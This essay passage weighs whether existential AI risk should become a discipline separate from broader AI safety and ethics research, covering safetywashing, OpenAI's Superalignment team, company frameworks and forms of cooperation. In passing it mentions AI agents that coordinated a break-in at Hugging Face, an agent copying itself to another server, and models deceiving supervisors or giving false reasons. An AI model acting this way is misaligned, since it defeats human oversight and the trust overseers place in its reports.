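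Suppose a committee can fund either a project that would prevent 100 deaths from faulty medical software or a project on loss of control that would prevent 1,000 expected deaths. Because the committee puts more trust in deaths it can count, it discounts the second figure by 95%, to 50, and funds the medical project. A committee that considered only catastrophic risks would have made the better choice, even though ignoring all other risks looks like a worse rule. But if people instead overrate extinction because it is vivid, restricting the field to catastrophic risks would build that mistake into how it chooses projects.

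Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the worry that the Safe Scenario would neglect catastrophic risks. They reply that work on those risks would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it reduced harm more than other work. They suspect it wouldn't reduce harm more, but they give no estimates.

The result depends heavily on how much a project is estimated to reduce the risk of extinction. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million prevents about 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today. Few studies of hiring software could prevent as much harm. A community that believed this figure and ranked projects strictly by expected harm would spend most of its money on preventing extinction, so the Safe Scenario would look much like the Catastrophic one. If the project lowered the chance by only one in 10 billion, it would prevent less than one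 expected death, and the community would probably fund something else. People who hope that a broad definition will protect research on bias or privacy are relying on low estimates like the second one.

### Projects that end up at the bottom of the list

The first drawback Harding and Kirk-Giannini list is that a field devoted to catastrophe would give low priority to useful work on other harms. They are right about the field, but other disciplines could still do that work. Cancer journals reject papers on heart disease, and this doesn't hurt heart patients, because cardiologists have their own journals. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare how much harm a single community prevents in each scenario, but a fair comparison would add up the harm that all the relevant disciplines prevent.

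AI ethics is already large enough to take on much of the work that a separate existential-risk discipline would neglect. If ethics researchers study hiring software well, job applicants are no worse off when existential-risk researchers ignore it.

Some projects could still fall between the fields. A better way to catch mistakes in AI-written hospital notes might be too ordinary for a journal of existential risk and too technical for an ethics conference. The side effects of safeguards would probably go unstudied too. If existential-risk researchers designed a system that reads every chatbot conversation to look for people planning biological attacks, they would judge it by how many attacks it could stop, and privacy researchers might not hear about it until companies were using it. Fearnley and Habli think a broad concept of safety helps people see how risks interact and which values they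 have to trade off.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also think a narrow field would be worse at reducing existential risk. They expect researchers with broader social and technical expertise to have new ideas about every kind of risk, including catastrophic ones. For example, they want people who study deception by AI systems to draw on research about misinformation. That research might help predict when a human supervisor will believe a false report from a system that has usually been right.

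This is a stronger argument than the one about priorities, because it holds even though AI ethics exists. An existential-risk researcher who never reads misinformation research gets no benefit from it, however good it is. But the argument only counts against a new discipline if separating the fields would stop researchers from reading each other's work.

### Experts whom nobody invites

A separate discipline could also narrow the advice governments get. A minister who wants a law on AI safety will invite AI safety experts. If all of them study extinction, the minister may hear from nobody who knows how a benefits system can wrongly flag families for fraud.

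Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 came fairly close to this kind of separation. Its organisers left present harms largely to other bodies, on the same argument that the work of several disciplines should be counted together. Whether that argument is a good one depends on how much influence those bodies had.

This drawback depends heavily on the new discipline's name. If existential-risk researchers reserved "AI safety" for themselves, an official who asked for safety experts would hear only from them. This wouldn't happen if they used a different name, so the argument counts mainly against reserving "AI safety".

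Even if officials invite people from both disciplines, the two may not have equal influence, because the discipline with more money can employ more people to write briefings and meet officials. But this can also happen within a single field, where the richer group may find it easier to speak for everyone.

### Gatekeeping

A field devoted to future catastrophe can accept an experiment on a present model only if the researchers claim that its findings will apply to future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that the quality of the experiment doesn't depend on this claim. They expect that in practice only researchers who already think AI safety is about catastrophe will make it, and that the field will therefore reject good work by everyone else.

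Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't cite any cases of reviewers doing this, but their prediction would be fairly easy to test. An editor could send some reviewers a paper with an introduction about errors in today's software, send others the same paper with an introduction about loss of control, and compare the scores. If the second version did much better at a safety workshop, that would support their prediction.

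Critch and Krueger's warning about a false sense of security is a good reason to ask authors why their results will carry over. In a comment on Scholl's LessWrong post *Safetywashing* (2022), one of the people behind "X-Risk Sheets" describes them as a questionnaire for researchers who claim that their paper reduces existential risk. A written answer is better than an unspoken assumption because reviewers can disagree with it. But the questionnaire becomes a barrier if a journal requires every author to claim that their paper reduces existential risk.

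Bo and colleagues warn that top-down efforts to unify research on AI safety and ethics could also lead to academic gatekeeping. For instance, a journal for all AI harms might require measurements from systems in use and reject theoretical work on systems that nobody has built. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument is about the people a narrow definition would exclude, but a fair comparison would also count those excluded by a broad field.

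### Results that nobody can check

Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that technical work is much easier to do and assess when the systems exist. Outsiders can check a company's claim that its chatbot is now harder to trick by trying to trick it. If a theorist claims that a method would keep a superintelligence under control, outsiders can look for errors in the reasoning but can't test the method. In a field with few tests, mistakes may last longer, and reputation may have more influence over whom people believe.

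Much of this difficulty comes from the subject itself, however. A superintelligence would be just as hard to test if the people studying it belonged to a broader field. A separate discipline would add to the difficulty only if it led them to run fewer experiments on present systems or to stop reading about other people's experiments. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which gives existential-risk researchers more reason to study present systems, whichever field they belong to.

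In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, a 2025 article for policymakers, Kasirzadeh answers the objection that solutions for present systems won't work on a superintelligence. She argues that safety engineering has always developed in small steps. Early aircraft inspections grew into today's strict airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. She accepts that AI presents "fundamentally different challenges", but thinks standards for releasing AI systems could develop similarly.

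The comparison with aircraft doesn't extend to an irreversible loss of control, and nobody knows whether developers of advanced AI will have decades to learn. But the comparison supports keeping existential-risk researchers in close contact with people who investigate ordinary failures.

### Safetywashing

Safetywashing means presenting work or a company as making AI safer when it does little or nothing for safety. The word is modelled on "greenwashing", for which the essay *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) gives the well-known example of hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment and saved money on laundry.

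Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that if "safety" refers only to future catastrophes, AI developers can talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. For example, a company might fund a small team to study superintelligence and have the team's head tell a parliamentary committee how seriously the company takes safety, while its lobbyists oppose a law that would make it liable for its chatbot's false medical advice. Kasirzadeh similarly expects less "compliance theatre" if companies have to meet measurable standards instead of writing pledges about preventing doomsday.

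A broad definition makes the opposite trick possible. One tactic Vaintrob describes is using "safety" to mean other things the public might want from AI, such as a lack of bias or hatefulness. A company could then publish impressive results on polite language without saying whether it can control its most capable agents.

Fearnley and Habli describe another risk of a broad concept of safety, drawing on research by Richard Ren and colleagues. When people confuse safety with other good qualities, developers can pass off general improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety. For example, a more knowledgeable model will score higher on a "safety" test that includes many medical questions, although it may be no harder to misuse and no easier to control. The confusion also makes it hard to work out which safety tests people need, or what they would have to give up for more safety.

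Other tactics on Vaintrob's list work under any definition of safety. A company can choose whichever idea of safety is most convenient, feature its safety team in the press while giving it little power, or encourage people to think worries about AI are crazy. The results are much the same. The public gets a false sense of progress, some people work for or invest in companies they would otherwise have avoided, and the companies have less reason to reduce the harm they do.

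The risk of safetywashing is therefore a reason to make companies say exactly which harm they claim to have reduced, but a poor reason to prefer either a narrow or a broad field. Vaintrob recommends more specific terms, such as "existential safety", along with outside evaluation and common standards, though she warns that companies may game the standards.

According to Fearnley and Habli, a broad concept of safety could even make developers more precise. Because "safety" might refer to physical injury, mental health or existential risk, developers who write a safety case for a system have to say which they mean and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. They don't have to do this in a press release about "safe AI". The requirement would be useful if somebody outside the company could reject a vague answer.

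The accusation of safetywashing is also easy to misuse. A researcher who finds the arguments about extinction unconvincing and works on preventing wrong diagnoses by medical AI is making AI safer and can honestly say so. It is also hard to prove that a company's safety efforts are a sham. Investigators can check a factory's environmental claims by measuring its emissions, but experts disagree about what would make a much more capable AI system safe.

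### Researchers, the public and lawmakers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh began their 2025 review of safety papers with three possible drawbacks of linking AI safety closely to existential risk:

- it may exclude researchers who are committed to AI safety but come to it from a different angle;
- it could mislead the public into thinking that AI safety is only about existential scenarios;
- it could make people who doubt those scenarios resist safety measures in general.

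Fearnley and Habli report that some people who work on safe and responsible AI don't want to associate themselves with effective altruism or longtermism. An engineer who makes medical software more reliable may have no opinion about the distant future, and may not want to attend conferences with people who do.

Kasirzadeh raises two concerns for policymakers. The public may come to believe that safeguards matter only in extreme situations, and practical lawmakers may be wary of anything that sounds like science fiction. She thinks societies may never agree on how likely extinction is, but they can agree that financial models should resist manipulation and that self-driving cars should obey speed limits.

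That works well for rules that people would want whatever they think about extinction, but less well for a rule that makes sense only if the danger is real, such as a ban on training systems above a certain level of ability. Lawmakers deciding on such a ban would need some view of how likely the danger is.

The review doesn't measure any of the three drawbacks. It shows that published safety research covers many subjects, and Kasirzadeh says roughly two-thirds of the papers propose or test practical ways to reduce a risk. But it can't show how many researchers stayed away, what the public believes or why a lawmaker voted against a bill. The survey experiments on the distraction argument don't test these claims either, because they measured how much people worried about different harms, not what people understood "AI safety" to mean.

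All three drawbacks come from using one name for both subjects, so a new discipline with its own name might reduce them. The engineer could work in AI safety without seeming to endorse claims about extinction. A lawmaker who thought existential risk was science fiction could still vote for safety standards. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want a more inclusive AI safety field, but these drawbacks count mainly against the reserved-name proposal.

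They also don't want people to stop studying existential risk, which they say remains an important subject. They expect a more varied group of researchers to bring fresh perspectives to it, and they think wider interest could lead to more funding for AI safety. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that stories about extinction already focus attention and money on critical problems. She replies that focus is useful until it crowds out other approaches or damages public trust, and that visible short-term benefits could help sustain spending on long-term risks. The second claim is plausible, since a regulator with a good record on medical software would find it easier to ask for powers over more dangerous systems. But it is a prediction about politics, and she offers no evidence that it has come true in other fields.

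### Research with human participants

*Studying People to Study AI* provides the best evidence about how researchers' backgrounds affect what they study. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They asked about research that collects data directly from people, for example through interviews, experiments or fieldwork.

People who study catastrophic risk need this kind of research too. In an "uplift" study, researchers randomly give some participants access to an AI system and compare what the two groups can do. The study could test whether a chatbot brings a novice closer to making a dangerous pathogen. The results depend on whether the tasks resemble what people would do outside the laboratory. Bo and colleagues write that social scientists and specialists in human–computer interaction have studied this problem, but that people who run uplift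 studies rarely use their work.

They draw a warning from explainable AI, a field that develops ways to show people why a model reached its decision. Many of its researchers assumed that explanations would help people work with AI, but later experiments found that explanations can lead people to rely too much on a system and make worse decisions. Existential-risk researchers could make a similar mistake if they design methods of human supervision without studying how supervisors behave.

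Participants rated how much various barriers had kept them from doing research with people, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time had the highest average rating (2.6), followed by lack of funding (2.3), lack of participants (1.8) and lack of collaborators (1.7). One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a study that would have cost about $300,000. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Each figure comes from one person, but they help explain why a young researcher might prefer to work with benchmarks.

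The study also found that technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than governance researchers or sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with its social setting. When considering four risks, including human extinction, sociotechnical researchers rated methods that involve people 0.74 points more useful than methods that don't. This difference was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers, and 0.33 points smaller for risks further in the future.

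If the 0.74 applies to serious risks that are already present, as the published model suggests, the preference for a serious future risk such as extinction would be about 0.4 points among sociotechnical researchers and less than 0.1 among technical ones. The technical researchers may be right that studies of people can't reveal much about a superintelligence. Several interviewees also criticised existing studies for poor design. But Bo and colleagues also found unfamiliarity, and one technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers.

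Supervisors pass some of these preferences on. One student's mentors opposed research with human participants. Another student described working on social questions in a doctorate while disguising it as ordinary AI research. Bo and colleagues recruited many of their participants at a conference meant for both communities. Even there, one interviewee said that the attempts at exchange "didn't quite work this year", and another said that the safety groups "have money and presence".

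People who go to such a conference are probably more open to other disciplines than most, and those who agreed to an interview were probably more interested in research with people. Bo and colleagues therefore think the real differences are larger than they measured.

The study shows that exchange between disciplines is valuable and already poor, but not that a formal boundary would make it poorer. An experiment with hundreds of participants takes as long and costs as much in a broad field as in a narrow one. A separate discipline could make it harder to find collaborators, but it could also fund such experiments itself. Bo and colleagues warn funders and conferences against "human-washing", in which researchers include human participants for appearances, without the skill or care to learn much from them. A broad field could easily encourage human-washing if it made studies with human participants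 compulsory.

### How much focus would have to gain

Nobody has measured the benefits or drawbacks of a separate discipline, but a hypothetical example shows which factors matter in comparing them. Suppose existential-risk researchers and researchers on other AI harms carry out a total of 100 projects. Each project is worth 1 unit to the group that did it, and 50 of them would each also be worth 1 unit to the other group if it used them.

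Let q1 be the chance that the other side uses such a project while the two share a field. The total value is then 100 + 50 × q1. A split lowers that chance to q2, but it also lets both sides concentrate on their own problems, which raises the value of each project to its own side by a share g. The total becomes 100 × (1 + g) + 50 × q2. The two totals are equal when

g = 0.5 × (q1 − q2).

If each side now uses everything of value in the other's work and a split would halve that, greater focus would have to make every project 25% more valuable to its own side to break even. If each side uses only 60% now and a split would reduce that to 50%, a 5% gain would be enough.

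The 0.5 in the formula is the share of projects useful to both sides. If only 10 of the 100 projects were useful to both, halving full exchange would require a gain of 5% instead of 25%. A project might also be worth much more to the other side than to the people who did it. For example, a method for finding errors in medical software might turn out to detect sabotage by an AI agent. If each of the 50 shared projects were worth 3 units to the other side, the fall in exchange from 60% to 50% would require a gain of 15%.

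The harm from a split therefore depends on how much existential-risk researchers and other AI safety researchers use each other's work. The co-authorship figures for AI safety and AI ethics don't measure this, because they describe the divide between those two fields rather than a divide within AI safety. To measure it, someone would have to count how often each group uses the other's tools and findings.

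Harding and Kirk-Giannini could also object to using today's level of exchange as the starting point, since they think it is too low. If shared conferences and mixed teams could raise it from 60% to 90%, a split that reduced it to 50% would give up 40 percentage points of possible exchange, and the gain from focus would have to be 20%, not 5%. But researchers would have to spend time on those conferences and teams, and the example doesn't account for that time.

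## Arrangements between full merger and full separation

Researchers can decide how closely to work together without merging into a single field or founding a new one. They can choose which problems to share, which laws to support together and which jobs to leave to specialists. Companies, governments and academics have already tried several such arrangements, but hardly anyone has studied the results.

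### Four ways of dealing with the other side

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four modes in which AI safety and AI ethics researchers deal with the tensions between them.

Radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other side. It can usefully expose hidden disagreements, such as whose evidence counts and how money affects which risks the public hears about. It can also turn into personal attacks, as when critics accuse the founders of AI safety of bad intentions or dismiss ethics researchers as "AI capability deniers".

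Under disengagement, researchers do their own work and ignore the dispute. This spares them a great deal of argument, but each side can go on believing a caricature of the other, for instance that every safety researcher is a committed longtermist. Officials who take advice from people with such beliefs may make worse decisions.

In compartmentalized coexistence, the two sides share a conference or a committee but keep to their own agendas. One group works on fairness and the other on alignment, and nobody asks how the two interact. This lets people who disagree deeply form a broad coalition and present a united front to regulators. But problems that belong to both groups may get no attention, or one side may borrow the other's language without changing what it does.

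Critical bridging means working together on selected problems while openly stating their remaining disagreements. Researchers might design a safety test together or hold a workshop where each side tries to refute the other. This takes more effort than coexistence, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concede that it could sometimes weaken AI governance where confrontation would do more good.

Their count of papers in each mode doesn't quite match these descriptions. They describe coexistence as lacking "substantive integration", but a paper falls into that group by scoring high on integration and low on discussion of the other field's positions. A paper might present a method that both protects people's privacy and makes a model harder to misuse, explain why the two problems are connected, and never mention the disagreement between the fields. It would count as coexistence, although it is a good example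 of cooperation. The 72 papers in this group may therefore contain more integration than the group's name implies.

A separate discipline of existential risk could deal with other researchers in any of these ways. Founding one would make disengagement easier but wouldn't require it.

### Sharing a problem: transparency

"Bridging" can mean connecting communities, reconciling worldviews or working on shared problems. A joint doctoral programme would connect communities. Reconciling worldviews would require, for example, some agreement on how much weight to give future generations compared with people who are badly off now. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue only for working on shared problems, which doesn't require the other two, although they expect it to bring the communities closer over time.

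Transparency is one such problem. Suppose a bank's language model denies a nurse a loan. An ethics researcher asks what explanation the nurse should get. Ethics papers study cases where people get no explanation, an unsuitable one, or one they can't act on. The researcher might use algorithmic recourse to find an explanation the nurse can act on.

A safety researcher is more likely to ask which computation inside the model led to the refusal, because she wants to predict, monitor and control what the model does. She might use circuit analysis, which tries to identify the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour.

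Both need to know whether an explanation is true. The explanation might be that the nurse's income was too low, when the decision depended on her postcode. To check, they can raise the income in the application and see whether the decision changes, then restore the income and change the postcode. The safety researcher can also alter the model's internal representation of the postcode. If changing the postcode changes the decision and raising the income doesn't, the bank gave the nurse a false reason, and the safety researcher has learned not to trust the model's explanations of its decisions.

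Their needs differ after that. The nurse wants a short reason that applies to her, not a circuit diagram. The safety researcher also wants to know how the model would behave in new situations, including when its inputs suggest nobody is checking. The two researchers can share a method for testing explanations even if they disagree about what explanations are for.

Records of training data could also serve both sides. Ethics researchers want to know whether developers used copyrighted, illegal or abusive material. Safety researchers study how data affects a model's abilities and what the model memorizes. The same record could help an artist find her pictures and a safety researcher work out whether a model had memorized a dangerous procedure or put it together by itself.

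Researchers rarely use this opportunity. Transparency and explanation methods appear in about 19% of the disengaged papers but only 3–10% of the papers in each of the other three modes. Papers that engage with the other field are more likely than disengaged ones to raise a group of risks that includes inaccessible automated decisions. So they often discuss a problem that transparency might help with but seldom study that remedy. These differences are not individually statistically significant, and they rely on labels that one person assigned from titles and abstracts.

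Another shared problem is that safeguards can interfere with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a proof by Ghazi and colleagues that learning is harder when it must be both robust and private than when it must be only one. A safety team that adds robustness may therefore make a privacy team's job harder without either team noticing.

They also suggest joint work on the risks from many AI systems acting together, which only six of the papers in the three smaller groups discussed. Safety researchers worry that individually safe systems may be unsafe as a group. Ethics researchers point out that systems built from the same components can share faults. Researchers from both fields can study a real case, in which agents exchanged messages before breaking into Hugging Face.

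### Replacing "near-term" and "long-term"

Some disputes might shrink if researchers described their work differently. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the usual two labels mix up four separate questions:

- **Capabilities:** does the research concern current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** does it concern immediate effects or effects far in the future?
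- **Certainty:** are those effects well understood or speculative?
- **Extremity:** does the research cover effects of every size or give priority to very large ones?

Each question has a range of possible answers. The table applies them to four subjects discussed earlier. Some of the entries are debatable.

| Subject | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Current | Immediate, possibly lasting | Fairly well understood | Serious for the people affected |
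| The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face | Current | Immediate | Well documented | Limited |
| AI surveillance that makes a dictatorship permanent | Current or somewhat better | Far into the future | Uncertain | Existential |
| Takeover by a superintelligence | Much more advanced | Permanent | Speculative | Existential |

The dictatorship fits neither of the old labels, because the technology may be nearly ready, but the worst effects would last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two labels have led researchers to neglect such cases. They ask, for example, whether injustices from present systems could affect inequality irreversibly.

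The labels have also obscured what people disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which few experts expected superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem in advance.

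They ask researchers to say what they mean by "near-term" or "long-term", to state the assumptions behind their priorities, and to find out why other people have different ones. This advice is easy to follow and would work equally well in one field or two, but it doesn't settle which projects a funder should support. Large effects are often less well understood than smaller ones, so the funder still has to decide how much certainty to give up for a chance of preventing something worse. Two researchers could also give the same four answers about a project and disagree about its value, because one of them gives priority to helping the worst off.

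The Cambridge essay *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends more research on AI's effects 5–15 years from now. It cites the Collingridge dilemma: people can't predict a technology's effects while it is still easy to change, and by the time they can see the effects, it is hard to change. The essay suggests that research at this middle distance might avoid both difficulties. It adds that individual groups can keep their near-term or long-term focus as long as the research community as a whole becomes more varied.

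The mid-term has become a less distinct category since 2020. Häggström noted that by 2024 many forecasts put the decisive breakthrough less than ten years away, which falls within the essay's mid-term range of 5–15 years. On those forecasts, someone studying mid-term effects would also have to study AGI. This makes dividing research by date less useful than it looked in 2020, and is some reason to keep the four questions apart.

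### Agreeing on a law for different reasons

People can also cooperate without agreeing on priorities. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes that the two sides look for "incompletely theorized agreements" on AI policy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term for cases where people agree on a decision but not on the theory behind it. For instance, judges with different philosophies of punishment can agree on a particular sentence.

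A law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents could win support from people with different concerns. A privacy campaigner might want the reports so that victims can claim compensation, while an existential-risk researcher might want early warning of systems that escape human control. They could lobby for the law together without either having to persuade the other.

Stix and Maas draw on earlier disputes about nanotechnology, genetic engineering and missile defence. Their example from genetic engineering is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. This made agreement easier but left those subjects for others to address.

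An agreement without shared reasons can easily break down. The privacy campaigner and the existential-risk researcher may disagree when Parliament has to define an "incident". A definition that requires harm to a person would exclude an AI agent that copies itself to another server and does no damage, while one that requires a risk of mass casualties would exclude a wrongly denied benefit. They could avoid the dispute by leaving the definition vague, but then companies would decide what to report. Stix and Maas recognise that such agreements may be only a stopgap, or may produce principles too vague to guide anyone.

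Bristow and colleagues list several open letters as examples of broad collaboration, including one to bring general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act and one to protect independent researchers who test AI systems. They also report that some people in AI ethics will cooperate only if the other side admits that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. Feelings were strong enough that Bristow and colleagues withheld some references and didn't name the people who commented on drafts.

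Stix and Maas don't ask for a full merger, and their proposal would work between separate disciplines. This weakens one argument against a split, because existential-risk researchers and AI ethics researchers could still campaign together for a law. Writing the law would be harder for them, since someone has to understand both existential risk and AI ethics well enough to notice when a definition leaves one out.

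### Separate teams inside AI companies

OpenAI separated the two kinds of work in July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike were to lead research on controlling superintelligence, aiming to solve the main technical problems in four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It said that work on misuse, bias, disinformation and the safety of existing products would continue elsewhere in the company.

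OpenAI's Superalignment team was close to what advocates of a separate discipline ask for, with a precise subject, specialist staff and a reserved budget. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after it began, spreading its work across other research groups. Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

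The episode shows that a reserved budget gives a team little protection if the people who promised it can ignore the promise. It is weaker evidence about whether to separate existential risk from present harms. By Leike's account, his team was losing out to product work, not to colleagues who worked on bias. A combined safety and ethics team would have faced the same competition, though it might have had more allies inside the company.

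Separate ethics teams have not been secure either. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team. The company had moved most of the team's members to other groups the year before. It kept a central office for responsible AI, but the layoffs removed people whose job was to apply its principles to product design.

Specialised teams remain common. Anthropic has had separate research teams for alignment and societal impacts, and Google DeepMind has had a team for AGI safety and alignment. An organisation chart doesn't show how closely such teams work with their colleagues, and nobody outside the companies has measured this.

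Communication can fail even between teams that deal with the same kind of risk, as it did when OpenAI missed warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. Merging ethics with safety would therefore not have fixed the problem, but a rule about who must be told of unusual behaviour might have.

Bristow and colleagues think separate teams can be a way to cooperate. Their first suggestion is an institution that gives different concerns to different teams or departments within a common framework. Hospitals, for example, have separate cardiology and oncology departments that follow the same patient safety rules. An AI company might similarly have separate teams for discrimination and loss of control, each with the power to delay a release. Someone would then be responsible for each risk, which a single large team can't guarantee.

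### Company frameworks and scorecards

Most AI companies divide harms by type in their safety frameworks, with triggers for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not for discrimination. Silva and Oduro name NVIDIA and Cohere as the exceptions, and Cohere's framework covers "harm in ordinary, non-malicious use", including discriminatory outcomes.

Defenders of the usual approach could say that these frameworks cover abilities that appear as models improve. A model either can or can't give a novice useful help with a pathogen, at least roughly, so a company can decide in advance how to respond when a test shows that it can. Discrimination doesn't first appear at a particular level of ability.

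But companies could set a threshold for discrimination, so leaving it out of their frameworks is a choice. American employment regulators have long used a "four-fifths rule", which treats a group's selection rate as a sign of possible discrimination if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. If hiring software accepts 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the ratio is 60%, and a framework could require the company to investigate before release. The rule is crude, though, and a general-purpose model has far more uses than a hiring test.

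The consequences of that choice are less clear. Silva and Oduro argue that frameworks decide which tests companies build, and that those tests influence which research can get funded and published. The first claim is plausible, because a company needs a test for every threshold it sets. The second would take more work to verify. A company may also handle discrimination under other policies. Anthropic, for example, has reported the results of bias tests in the documents it publishes with new models. Unlike crossing a framework's threshold, a bad result on such a test doesn't automatically trigger anything. To find out whether this difference matters, researchers could check whether NVIDIA or Cohere has ever delayed or changed a product because of its broader framework.

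A single scorecard can cover both subjects and grade them separately. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 AI Safety Index graded seven companies in six areas, including "current harms" and "existential safety". No company got better than a D for existential safety, although Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+.

A single grade would have hidden this. If a B is worth 3 points, a C 2 and a D 1, a company with a B for current harms and a D for existential safety has the same average as a company with two Cs. With separate grades, a company can't offset poor control of its most capable agents with polite chatbots, or the reverse. Readers who care about only one kind of harm can also ignore the other grade, without needing a separate index.

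### Bodies that bring the two together

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), led by Stuart Russell, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite it as a recent attempt to create "hybrid communities" of people who know both AI safety and AI ethics. They also suggest joint doctoral programmes, shared standards for peer review, and groups from both fields that test AI systems together.

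Whether IASEAI produces critical bridging or only coexistence depends on what its members do there. A programme with a session on fairness followed by one on loss of control would at least put both groups in the same place. Members who met there and went on to write papers or design tests together would be better evidence of bridging, but the association is still too young for such a record to mean much.

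The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers labour-market effects and loss of control in one document, with one advisory panel. Readers can still read one chapter and skip the rest, so the report could also be an example of coexistence. But it gives governments a common reference, which critics can use too. Silva and Oduro cite it as evidence of what company frameworks leave out. They also cite it as an example of defining safety around weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so its range of subjects has not convinced everyone that its priorities are broad.

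A joint body can include both kinds of expert and still leave one side feeling like outsiders. Who chairs the meetings, writes the summary and pays for the staff probably matters as much as who contributes.

### Shared venues, mixed teams and open funding

Harding and Kirk-Giannini end their paper by recommending that researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic harms publish and present their work in the same places, and create new venues if the existing ones can't accommodate both. They also think people who study toxic language should follow research on the inner workings of models, and that AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They want funders of AI safety to be open to projects that don't claim to reduce catastrophic or existential risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect many readers to find these recommendations "obviously sensible".

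The recommendation on venues is the easiest to support. Large machine-learning conferences already accept papers on both kinds of harm, and nothing suggests that this hurts work on either. But sharing a venue doesn't guarantee that people talk to each other. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees complained that they didn't at a conference meant for both communities. Organisers could do more when they assign reviewers. A paper on content filters, for example, could go to one reviewer who knows about attacks on models and another who knows which groups of people filters tend to silence.

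The record doesn't support the recommendation on teams. OpenAI's separate team failed, but apparently because the company didn't give it what it had promised. Microsoft spread most of its ethics specialists across other groups and then laid off those who remained. A company can easily cut a separate team or overrule dispersed specialists, so how much authority these people have may matter more than how they are organized. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could reply that no large company has tried the arrangement they want, a single well-supported team that covers every harm. That may be true, but it also means they have no successful example to cite.

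The objection to separate teams is more convincing against teams that never have to consult each other. A company could keep its specialists apart for most of the week but require both groups to sign off on a new safeguard. The privacy team would then hear about a system for monitoring users before the company switched it on.

The recommendation on funding has the least evidence behind it and is perhaps also the least expensive. A foundation that drops the requirement to mention existential risk will get applications from people who didn't apply before, and can reject the ones it finds weak, though it might have to pay for more reviewers. It could still reserve half its budget for research on loss of control, because an engineer with a good method for detecting deceptive models can contribute whatever she thinks about human extinction.
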